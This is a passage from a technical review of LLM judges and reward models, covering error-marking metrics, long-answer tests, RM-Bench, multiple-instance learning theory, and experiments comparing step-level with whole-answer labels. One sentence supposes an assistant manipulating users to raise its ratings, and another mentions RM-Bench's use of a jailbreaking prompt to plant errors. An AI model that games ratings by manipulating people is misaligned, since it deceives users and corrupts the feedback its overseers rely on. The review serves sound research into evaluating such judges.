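Using a judge that marks individual errors doesn't necessarily solve the problem of missed errors. xCOMET, a successor to COMET, outputs a score and marks the words it considers wrong, with a severity for each. Kanojia and colleagues found that it marked 6.77 errors per paragraph on a set where a human annotator marked 0.72, a ratio of 9.4. For the East Asian languages in the set, the ratio reached 39 to 42. It also called errors major or critical when people called them minor. Its error count correlated only weakly with the human quality score, at −0.14, compared with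 −0.69 for the human error count. It didn't reliably catch the wrong-language problem either, because it marked few errors in fluent Russian.

The annotators may be responsible for some of the excess. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark 600 English–Russian translations and compared other annotations with the linguists'.

| Compared with expert linguists | Recall | Precision |
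|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3% | 36.4% |
| Another expert | 46.8% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with two worked examples | 51.5% | 46.2% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of errors marked relative to the experts. The WMT annotators marked about a fifth as many errors as the experts, and xCOMET marked about half as many, so on this set xCOMET marked 2.5 times as many as the WMT annotators. This suggests that sparse human marking inflated the 9.4 ratio in the earlier study, but it doesn't give a corrected ratio, because the languages and the size of the xCOMET model differ between the two studies.

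xCOMET still does badly here. Nearly two-thirds of its marks match no expert error, and it misses more than four-fifths of the errors that experts found. A developer who switches from a single score to marked errors can end up with more false alarms and still miss most of the faults. The GPT-5.4 judge shows that this isn't inevitable, since it matches the experts about as well as another expert does. Experts themselves agree on fewer than half of the marks, which limits what any of these figures can show.

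### A false statement in a long answer

Translation judges read short segments and usually have a source text to compare them with. Judges of long answers often have neither advantage. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) used what they call a needle-in-a-haystack test to check whether an error's position affects a judge's chance of noticing it.

The researchers took 100 instructions, leaving out mathematical reasoning because an inserted error would break the argument around it. For each instruction, Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two copies of each answer, then inserted a false statement into one and a similar but true statement at the same place in the other. GPT-4o had written the false statements to fit the surrounding text. A second set paired harmful phrases with harmless ones. The judge was counted as correct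 if it preferred the copy with the true or harmless insertion.

The matching matters because any inserted sentence could disturb the flow, and a judge might mark an answer down for that alone. When both copies have an insertion, they differ mainly in whether the inserted sentence is true (or safe).

The number of insertions rose with length, at one per 1,000 tokens, and the test contains 7,200 pairs. That total is what one would get if every insertion made its own pair:

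$$2 \times 100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) = 7{,}200$$

If so, each combination of length and position has 100 pairs for facts and 100 for safety. An accuracy of 80% on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about eight points, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single result.

Huang and colleagues tested two judges. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is a classifier trained on preferences between whole answers. Its accuracy depended little on the length of the answer, but it was clearly better when the error came near the end. GPT-4o, prompted to judge in words, did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse on longer ones. It was also weaker on errors in the middle than at either end, a familiar problem for language models reading long documents.

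Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier is biased because both members of a training pair begin with the same instruction, so they differ mostly in their later part. This conjecture could explain why the instruction has little effect on the classifier's score, but not why the end of the answer would affect it more than the beginning. The bias might also arise because classifiers usually take their score from the last token, which may give later text more influence. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

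The team also trained new judges of both kinds on preference pairs grouped by length. The classifiers did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, while the generative judges tended to do better after training on longer answers. This fits the difference in how the judges handled length.

The test probably overstates how well both judges would do in normal use. It compares near-identical answers, so even a slight drop in score counts as detecting the error. The same was true of the swapped-number test that COMET mostly passed. A tiny penalty for one false sentence would rarely decide which of two independently written 8,000-token answers scored higher.

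### RM-Bench: subtle errors and attractive formatting

Both judges in the needle test are old, and scores on another benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), show how much has changed since. The benchmark consists of pairs of answers, one of which contains a subtle error. For chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, the researchers used a jailbreaking prompt to insert factual errors, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed, so the errors in those subjects are GPT-4o's own mistakes.

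In one example, a reward model scored two sentences about Schrödinger's cat that differ by a single word. It gave 4.48 to the correct sentence, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the wrong one, which says entanglement. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66, above the correct one's.

To measure this attraction to longer text, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. They then paired every correct version with every wrong one, giving nine comparisons. Three are "normal", with both answers in the same style, and three are "easy", with the correct answer in the more elaborate style. The other three are "hard" because the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), in a study of bias in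 reward models, describes this as style pointing against correctness.

The best judge in 2024, an earlier version of the classifier from the needle test, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. The normal score is the best guide to missed errors, since style can't help or hurt there. On hard comparisons, a judge that noticed neither errors nor style would guess and score about 50%, so the lower score means the elaborate style misled the judge.

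Judges now score much higher on RM-Bench. The needle test's classifier gets about 65% overall, while Skywork-Reward-V2, its 2025 successor of the same size, gets 92.8% in *Skill-RM*'s comparison (2026). Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that a variant trained on more data reaches 96.0% overall and 93.5% on the hard comparisons. The needle test's results may therefore not hold for current judges, and somebody should repeat the test with them.

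These newer judges still learned only from preferences between whole answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The main change was in the data. The Skywork team selected 26 million pairs and required its human annotators to use a search engine for factual questions and have code run before giving a verdict. Language models then labelled far more pairs, using those verdicts as examples. A single verdict on a whole answer carries information that a casual reader's preference doesn't when the annotator has looked up, for example, the difference between superposition and entanglement.

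Not every recent judge has improved as much. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to list the differences between two answers before choosing. It averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench, which they call state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. Its scores ranged from 92.4% on safety to 63.2% on code, where a small mistake can break an otherwise good program.

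High scores on RM-Bench are also weak evidence of how well a judge handles long answers, since even the benchmark's longest category averages only about 720 tokens. Long-form RewardBench includes pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions that average around 6,000 tokens. On these, the Skywork judge that scores 92.8% on RM-Bench picks the correct solution 71.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that writes out its judgments, does so 90.2% of the time. Length isn't the only reason for Skywork's drop, since many of the problems come from mathematical olympiads. Huang and colleagues attribute Gemini's advantage to its written reasoning.

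## What can a learner infer about single steps from one label for the whole?

The Skywork-Reward-V2 judges learned from labels for whole answers only, yet they can detect a single wrong word, so those labels must carry some information about individual sentences. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of inference *multiple-instance learning* and have studied it since about 1990, mostly with molecules and images.

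### Bags and instances

In multiple-instance learning, the training data come in *bags* of *instances*, and only the bags have labels. Under the standard rule, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) gives the example of a molecule that flexes into many shapes and binds to a receptor if any of them fits. A chemist can test whether the molecule binds, but finding out which shape binds is much harder.

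For a judge, the episode is the bag, each step is an instance, and "positive" means faulty. A rejected episode then contains at least one faulty step, and an accepted episode contains none. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) applies this framework to hallucinations. Each answer is a bag of the language model's internal states, one per token, with a single label for whether the answer contains a hallucination.

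A learner can aim to label new bags (here, whole episodes) or new instances (single steps). The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) warns that performance on bags is not representative of performance on instances. For example, a judge that flags the wrong step in a bad solution still rejects the solution, so its label for the episode is correct.

### Three ways steps can determine the label

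*Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) covers the standard rule and other ways a bag's label can depend on its instances. Let $p_t$ be the judge's probability that step $t$ is correct. If a single bad step makes the whole episode bad, and errors in different steps are independent, the probability that the episode is good is the product of the $p_t$. If the worst step determines the score, the episode's score is the smallest $p_t$. The score can also be the sum of the step values.

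| Rule | Steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 | 100 steps at 0.99 | A task it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad step spoils it (product) | 0.405 | 0.37 | A mathematical proof |
| Worst step sets the score (minimum) | 0.5 | 0.99 | A check for harmful content |
| Step values add up (sum) | 2.3 | 99 | An essay, where strengths offset weaknesses |

With yes-or-no step verdicts, the product and the minimum are always equal. They can differ when the judge is unsure, because the minimum ignores how small risks accumulate over a long solution. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, uses a hundred-step example to argue against adding up step scores in reasoning tasks. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only about 37%.

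The rule also determines which steps' scores change when the judge learns from a label. Under the minimum, the judge adjusts only the lowest score, so if that step is correct, the whole adjustment for the error goes to the wrong step. Under a sum or an average, the judge adjusts every step's score equally, so in a 1,000-token answer the one token that matters gets a thousandth of the total adjustment. Fujikawa and Sato point out that averaging dilutes the evidence in this way when an error occupies a small part of a response. Their detector instead computes many learned features for each token and keeps each feature's maximum across the tokens, so different tokens can supply different parts of the evidence.

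Human verdicts on prose don't follow any of these rules exactly. A labeler who accepts the answer about atmospheric gases despite its false sentence about carbon dioxide is closer to adding up the steps. If a developer then trains a judge on the assumption that any bad step spoils an episode, that label will teach the judge that the false sentence is true.

### How a rejected episode spreads the blame

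Suppose one bad step really does spoil an episode, and people apply that rule perfectly. The judge gives step $t$ a raw score $z_t$ and converts it into a probability, $p_t = \sigma(z_t)$. With $P$ as the product of these probabilities, the cross-entropy loss for a rejected episode is $-\log(1-P)$. A small increase in $z_t$ raises $P$ at the rate $P(1-p_t)$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_t}\big[-\log(1-P)\big] = \frac{P\,(1-p_t)}{1-P}$$

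Training lowers each score in proportion to this quantity, the push against step $t$. In *Multiple Instance Boosting for Object Detection*, Viola, Platt and Zhang derived an equivalent formula for finding people in video images. Their bags held many overlapping windows around each person, and the learner had to learn which windows to use.

Take a rejected solution with three steps, to which the judge gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Their product is $P = 0.405$, so $P/(1-P) = 0.68$. The push is $0.68 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ on each of the first two steps and $0.68 \times 0.5 = 0.34$ on the third. If the fault is actually in the first step, the third step is pushed five times as hard as the faulty one.

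Step-level labels would instead push down by $p_t$ on a step that a person has marked wrong and push up by $1-p_t$ on a step marked correct.

| | Step 1 (faulty), at 0.9 | Step 2, at 0.9 | Step 3, at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label: "rejected" | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.34 |
| Three step labels | −0.90 | +0.10 | +0.50 |

Training on the episode label mainly lowers the probabilities that the judge had already set low. If training continues on this episode alone, in small updates, the third step's probability reaches 0.05 while the faulty step's is still 0.85. The judge then correctly rejects the solution, but because of the wrong step. By that point the loss has fallen from 0.52 to 0.04, so further training would do little to correct the faulty step's probability.

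Accepted episodes can offset the downward push that a valid step gets from a rejected episode. The loss on an accepted episode is $-\log P$, the sum of $-\log p_t$ over the steps, so each step gets an upward push of $1-p_t$. Each step would get the same push if a person had marked every step correct. Suppose the third step of a rejected solution is an unusual but valid substitution that also appears in an accepted solution. If its probability is 0.05, the accepted solution pushes it up by 0.95, while the rejected one pushes it down by only 0.04.

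Once enough accepted solutions have raised steps like the second and third to 0.99, the learner can find the error in the rejected solution by elimination. With the faulty step at 0.9, the push against it is 0.75, nearly as strong as the 0.90 from a step-level label, while the push against each of the others is 0.07.

This calculation lets each step's score change independently. In a neural network the steps share weights, so lowering one score also lowers the scores of similar steps. This lets a judge apply what it learned about the substitution in one solution to others, but it can also lower the scores of correct steps. Many whole-answer reward models produce only a single score, with no $p_t$ for each step, so a developer can't inspect how much each step lowered it.

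### When copied labels are good enough

Outcome reward models are trained by copying a solution's label to each of its tokens, which mislabels every correct step in a failed solution. If a single bad step is enough to fail a solution, these errors all go in one direction, because a faulty step is never labeled "accepted". Blum and Kalai's *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* shows that multiple-instance learning reduces to ordinary classification with this one-sided noise when instances are drawn independently from one distribution.

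The noise gets worse as episodes get longer. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of being faulty, independently of the others:

| Steps in the episode | Faulty steps with the label "rejected" | Correct steps with the label "rejected" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 8% |
| 50 | 100% | 63% |
| 200 | 100% | 98% |

A learner with unlimited data could separate the two kinds of step in episodes of any length, but at 200 steps it has to detect a difference of less than two percentage points.

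Steps in a real solution aren't independent, since each builds on those before it. Doran and Ray replace independence with a weaker condition: every harmless instance must have at least some minimum probability, $\gamma$, of appearing in a negative bag. For a judge, this means that every kind of correct step must sometimes appear in an accepted episode. Faulty steps then appear only in rejected episodes, while correct steps appear in them at most $1-\gamma$ of the time, so a learner can rank steps by how often people reject the episodes containing them. Ordinary supervised learning does roughly this when each step is given its episode's label. Doran and Ray's tests on 55 datasets supported the prediction. Their theory helps explain how an outcome reward model could produce useful token scores without token labels.

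The framework allows for people rejecting an episode that has nothing wrong with it, but not for people accepting an episode that contains a faulty step, which is the mistake they make with prose. Suppose people reject 30% of answers that contain a wrong date but 60% of answers that open with a rambling paragraph. A learner that ranks sentences by rejection rate will rank rambling as the more serious fault, and more answers of the same kind will only strengthen that ranking.

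### Two judges that fit every label

Even perfect labels are sometimes not enough to show a learner which part of an example they refer to. Doran and Ray imagine a learner that has to recognise spoons from photographs labelled only "spoon" or "no spoon". If spoons and forks appear only together, the learner can't tell which of the two the label refers to.

The same thing can happen with research reports. Suppose every report in the training set that cites an invented study also ends with "More research is needed", and no other report ends that way. Judge A marks these reports down for the invented study, while Judge B marks them down for the closing sentence.

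| Report contains | Judge A | Judge B | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented study and closing sentence | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| Neither | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| Invented study only | Reject | Accept | No |
| Closing sentence only | Accept | Reject | No |

Both judges fit every episode label, and more reports of the first two kinds, however many, wouldn't separate them. A test set from the same source wouldn't separate them either, because both judges would agree with people equally often on it. A single accepted report that ends with "More research is needed" would rule out Judge B, as would one step-level label on the invented study.

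If step values add up to the total score, the label is even more ambiguous. If the two sentences together lower a report's score by 1, they could be worth −1 and 0, 0 and −1, or −5 and +4.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains in the additive case, even with unlimited data. They describe an episode as a series of moves between *states*, where a state is the situation the agent is in. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$, with zero at the start and the end. Then change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

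$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, unrelated to Doran and Ray's minimum probability. When the agent adds up the discounted rewards over an episode, each $\Phi$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. The total stays the same, and a learner cannot detect the change from any label based on totals. Skalse and colleagues proved that, among steps the agent can reach, this is the only change to the rewards that a learner cannot detect from exact episode totals. Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole episodes leave slightly more undetermined, because the starting states may then share any constant $\Phi$.

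Here is a small case without discounting. A solver makes a valid substitution, then either makes a sign error or does the algebra correctly. Setting $\Phi = -1$ for the state after the substitution gives:

| | Original step values | Altered step values |
|---|---|---|
| Valid substitution | 0 | −1 |
| Then a sign error | −1 | 0 |
| Or correct algebra | 0 | +1 |
| Total with the sign error | −1 | −1 |
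| Total with correct algebra | 0 | 0 |

The ambiguity doesn't affect which step a solver learns to choose, but it makes the values unreliable for locating errors. A solver trained on either set of values learns to do the algebra correctly, because that scores 1 higher than the sign error in both columns. But someone who used the altered values to find mistakes would flag the valid substitution and accept the sign error.

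Comparing parts of episodes would remove the ambiguity about single steps. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, the learner can recover the reward for every possible step. Their proof assumes unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so it describes a best case.

### Learning what to do from one signal per episode

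Several theorems show that an agent can learn to act well from a single signal per episode. They are about the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, and success in them is defined by the quality of the episodes the policy produces.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) assumes that the label is the sum of the step rewards plus noise, and that the numbers of states and actions are limited. Each episode then gives one linear equation in the step rewards. If one episode contains step $x$ twice and step $y$ once and scores 2, and another contains $x$ once and $y$ twice and scores 1, then $x$ is worth 1 and $y$ is worth 0. With noisy scores and many episodes, the learner solves the equations approximately by least squares. The paper's algorithms also encourage the agent to explore where its estimates are uncertain.

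The guarantees for learning from whole-episode labels are bounds on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy. Regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The agent can achieve this without learning the right value for each step. If two steps always occur together, their separate values can't be learned, but the agent loses nothing because no policy can take one without the other. The bounds also grow with the number of states. If the state is all the text written so far, there are so many states that the bounds give no useful guarantee for a language model.

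Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, weaken the signal to one pass or fail. They assume that the probability of a pass is

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\tau) = \sigma\big(w^\top \phi(\tau)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the whole episode, $\phi(\tau)$ is a known list of its features and $w$ is an unknown set of weights of limited size. The learner fits $w$ with a cross-entropy loss, much as a developer fits a pass/fail judge, and adds a bonus for episodes it is unsure about. Regret again grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ episodes. The proof shows that the optimistic estimate is very likely at least as high as the best policy's true value, and that the gap between estimate and reality closes as data accumulate.

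This result doesn't require individual steps to have values, and whether an action is good may depend on everything that came before it. The agent can therefore learn a nearly optimal policy even when "which step was wrong?" has no answer. But somebody has to supply the right features, which is most of the difficulty for written answers. Finding the optimistic policy can also be computationally hard. The efficient version needs features that add up over steps, and it assumes that the agent can explore all of those features.

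### When totals are nearly as good as step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare the two kinds of supervision directly. Their learner has a fixed dataset of $n$ episodes, each with a total reward, and fits a model of the step rewards by least squares on the totals. The true step rewards must be among the candidates in a set $\mathcal{R}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of any policy $\pi$ is then at most a constant times

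$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $C$, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which $\pi$ is more likely than the data-collecting policy to reach any particular state and take any particular action there. According to the formula, doubling the length of the episodes could require up to eight times as much data. The data requirement grows only polynomially with episode length, and in that sense outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision.

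Earlier analyses had suggested something much worse because they measured coverage over whole episodes. Suppose a policy always takes an action that the data-collecting policy takes half the time, and the action doesn't affect later states. The coverage factor is 2 for each step, but $2^{20}$, about a million, for an episode of 20 steps.

The proof must handle step errors that cancel within an episode. A fitted model might score the first half too high and the second half too low, and still get the total right. But suppose many episodes reach the same state by different routes. What happens next depends only on that state, so if the errors before it varied a lot between routes, the errors in the totals would vary too. Accurate totals therefore require the error before any commonly visited state to be nearly the same for every route, and likewise for the error after it. A new policy with good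 coverage mostly visits those same states, so its totals are accurate as well.

Errors can be nearly the same on every route into a state without being nearly zero. The model can still be 1 too low on every route in and 1 too high on every route out, as in the substitution example. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that accurate totals can't rule out large step errors with opposite signs. Their theorem supports using outcome labels to train a policy, but it isn't evidence that the fitted step scores locate errors.

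The coverage assumption is also hard to meet for language models. If the state is the complete text so far, each state can be reached by only one route, so covering the states means covering whole episodes. Jia and colleagues make this point about a related token-by-token training method. The better bound requires states that many episodes share, such as "has correctly reduced the problem to a quadratic".

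Without good coverage, learning from totals can take far more episodes than learning from step rewards. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that collect their own data. With good coverage, totals are again almost as good as step rewards. But they also construct two-step tasks whose rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. An agent that sees each step's reward needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. If it sees only the total, even getting within 0.1 takes a number of episodes exponential in $d$. They prove that learning from totals in these tasks is as hard as a known search problem in which nearly every guess gets the same uninformative reward. Since the tasks have only two steps, long episodes are not the only source of difficulty.

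### How quickly evidence about an early step fades

Emadi asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether a particular step was good or bad, a question closer to error detection. The number depends on how much the later steps obscure that step's effect. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. An early mistake makes failure more likely, but some solutions recover and others fail for unrelated reasons.

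Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the good and bad cases are immediately after step $t$, using a standard statistical distance called chi-squared divergence. Each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of that distance. In the on-track/off-track example, $\eta = (1 - 2\times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$. With $H-t$ steps remaining, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ survives to the outcome. A standard result on hypothesis testing then gives the minimum number of outcomes:

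$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed probability of a false alarm plus that of a miss. With $\Delta^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, judging a step 20 steps from the end takes at least 55 outcomes. At 60 steps from the end it takes about 250,000.

Turning the formula round gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which $n$ outcomes could still be enough:

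$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

For $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million outcomes, Emadi puts the horizon at about 110 steps. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.7 instead shortens the horizon to about 32 steps.

The bound depends on $\eta$ being below 1. If every step leads with certainty to a distinct next state, evidence about earlier steps does not fade. Evidence can fade even when no solution recovers from a mistake, because a later fatal error hides whether an earlier one occurred. If each later step has a 2% chance of such an error, $\eta$ is at most 0.98, which allows a much longer horizon. The result also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, once the analyst has grouped different wordings of the same content.

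Emadi's result is compatible with that of Jia and colleagues. In Emadi's setting, the coverage factor grows exponentially with episode length, which puts it outside the favorable case that Jia and colleagues describe. The two results also concern different quantities, since an estimate of a policy's average reward can be accurate even when the verdict on one of its steps is wrong.

Emadi's bound covers tests that use only the final outcomes. A judge also reads the steps, so it can sometimes get around this limit. For example, if some solutions drop a minus sign in the second-to-last line, where the outcome is still informative, a judge can learn to recognise that mistake in the first line of a much longer solution. The limit should matter most for faults that occur only early on, such as choosing a bad plan, because those never appear close to an outcome.

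## Do judges trained on step or sentence labels beat judges trained on whole-answer labels?

In theory, a judge can learn something about single steps from outcome labels alone. Only experiments can show whether it learns as much as it would from step labels. The first such experiments were in mathematics.

### Grade-school problems: almost no difference

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two judges on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The outcome-trained judge learned from 96 model-written solutions to each training problem, each labeled only by whether its final answer was right. For the step-trained judge, people read 1,560 solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels. Because this set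 was small, the team started from the finished outcome-trained judge, so the step-trained judge learned from both kinds of label.

The researchers then had a model write 96 solutions to each test problem and used a judge's scores to choose one. Final-answer error is the share of problems where the chosen solution has the wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of right-answer solutions in which people found at least one wrong step. In one right-answer solution, the model correctly answers that a man who uses six face masks a day uses 12 in two days, but one of its steps states that "there are 2 days in a day".

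| How the team chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no judge | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Judge with added step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Using either judge was much better than using none, but reasoning error differed by only 0.9 points between the two. That is about two solutions, since people checked 200 solutions with right answers for each method.

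The outcome-trained judge also matched human step labels more often (85% of the time) than the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). The 85% is an aggregate figure, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong steps the judge caught. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the judge than working out the final answer itself. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a bad answer. Elsewhere a bad step can improve the label, as when an assistant manipulates its users into giving higher ratings.

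The judge's scores may have been a better training signal than the final answers it learned from. A solver trained on every solution that reached the right answer had a reasoning error of 12.4%, compared with 5.5% for one trained on the solutions that the outcome-trained judge scored highest. However, the raters disagreed a lot about the first solver. Its reasoning error would be 2.1% if both raters had to object to a solution and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

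### Competition problems: a clear advantage for step labels

A year later, Lightman and colleagues used stronger models, far more human labels and the harder MATH dataset of competition problems. Each judge chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. The step-trained judge chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems. The outcome-trained judge did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the step-trained judge scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained judge.

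These figures don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two judges trained on different solutions. The outcome-trained judge had the advantage of more than ten times as many, sampled at random. The step-trained judge benefited from how the team selected its solutions. They chose ones that an earlier version of the judge had rated highly despite wrong final answers, so each exposed a mistake the judge was making. The team couldn't simply train both judges on the selected solutions, because most had wrong answers and would have given the outcome-trained judge a lopsided dataset.

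They therefore ran a second comparison with much smaller models. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways, using the large step-trained judge in place of people:

| Label | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Steps | The large judge's verdict on each step, up to the first error |
| Whole solution | One verdict from the large judge |
| Final answer | Whether the answer is right |

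The step labels stopped at the first error, so they added only that error's location to the whole-solution verdict. When the small judges each chose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every training set size. The one trained on the large judge's whole-solution verdicts came second, and the one trained on final answers came third. The first judge's lead over the second shows that the error's location is useful in itself. The second did better than the third because the final-answer check wrongly labels solutions correct when they reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

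This is the best-controlled evidence for step labels in mathematics, but it has two weaknesses. The labels came from a model, whose verdicts may be easier for a small judge to imitate than people's. The test also checked only whether the chosen solution had the right final answer, not whether the judge had located the error.

In the same setup, choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made step labelling roughly 2.6 times as data-efficient, so selection may account for a good part of the large judge's advantage.

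Step labels may have helped so much more on MATH than on GSM8K partly because final answers are less reliable as labels on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions with correct final answers. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH and 51.8% from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. On GSM8K, a correct answer almost always means that every step is correct, so step labels add little.

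### Long answers: better results, but two changes at once

Wu and colleagues moved the comparison to prose. Their annotators marked three types of error in answers to factual questions, each at a different level of detail:

| Error type | Unit that the judge scores |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence |
| False or unsupported facts | Sentence |
| Missing information | Whole answer |

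The team trained a separate judge for each type of error on about 2,800 answers. For comparison, the same workers ranked four answers to each question, and the team trained a single preference judge on the rankings. When two workers labelled the same material, they agreed more often about each type of error than about which answer was better overall.

The researchers then trained a small language model against each set of judges and had people check the answers to 200 test questions. The model trained on the three detailed rewards made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text. The model trained on preferences also made fewer factual errors than before training, but it became more irrelevant and repetitive. People rated the detailed-reward model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest.

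These checks used the same error types that the detailed judges were trained on, which favours that method. On overall quality, where preference labels ought to help most, workers preferred the first model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the second's in 24.5%. With 200 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the detailed rewards both located errors and replaced one vague question ("which answer is better?") with three narrower ones. The narrower questions seem to have helped on their own. The judge of missing information picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the preference judge picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. Both gave a single score to the whole answer, so locating errors can't explain the gap.

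Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reward location in an experiment on toxic text. They used the same toxicity scorer throughout, but gave the model either one reward at the end or a reward after each sentence. The average worst-case toxicity was 0.130 with one reward and 0.081 with a reward per sentence, and the text was also more fluent with a reward per sentence. The gain came from where the reward was given, not from better labels.

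### Search answers: a judge that reasons about each sentence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, tested the judges themselves on both sentences and whole answers. They collected 8,648 answers to questions from Tencent's search engine, and annotators checked the truth of all 93,322 sentences. About 13% were wrong. The researchers then trained three kinds of judge from the same 32-billion-parameter model:

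- The outcome-trained judge learned one score per answer, based on the share of its sentences that were wrong.
- The process-trained judge learned a verdict on each sentence.
- The "thinking" judge learned to decide whether a sentence agrees with the supporting documents, write a reason, and then decide whether it is true.

The thinking judge treats agreement with a document and truth as separate questions, because a sentence can seem to follow a reliable document and still be wrong. In the paper's example, a document gives 1949 as the year the novel *1984* was published, and an answer states that George Orwell wrote it that year, although he wrote it in 1948.

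| Judge | F1 on wrong sentences | Finds the worst answer to a question |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Process-trained | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Thinking | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| Thinking, with reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Sentence labels helped on both measures, but none of the judges performed well. For comparison, a judge that flagged every sentence in the test set would have an F1 of about 0.22. The sentence comparison is also unfair to the outcome-trained judge, which scores only whole answers. The researchers copied each answer's score onto all of its sentences, so its scores could not show which sentence was wrong.

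Finding the worst answer is a fairer test. On that test, the process-trained judge leads by 2.6 points across 214 questions. That is a difference of five to six questions, which is too few to rule out chance. The outcome-trained judge also had unusually good labels, because someone had checked every sentence before the researchers computed each answer's score. A rater who gave one quick verdict would miss some of the errors that this check caught, so sentence labels might have a larger advantage in practice.

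The thinking judge's training data contained more information than the process-trained judge's. A version trained on the document-agreement labels but not the written reasons scored 0.324 on sentences, so the reasons improved the score slightly. Reinforcement learning at first made the judge worse, because most sentences are true and it could get most of the reward by accepting them. The training helped only after Ma and colleagues added an extra reward for catching wrong sentences and a penalty for missing them.

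### Which comparisons are fair?

A fair comparison would use the same episodes for both judges and spend the same amount on each judge's labels. None of the comparisons between kinds of human label does both.

| Comparison | Same episodes? | Same labelling cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | No | No |
| Lightman and colleagues, large models | No | No |
| Lightman and colleagues, small models | Yes | No (a model supplied the labels) |
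| Wu and colleagues, long answers | Same questions, different answers | About the same time per question |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | No |

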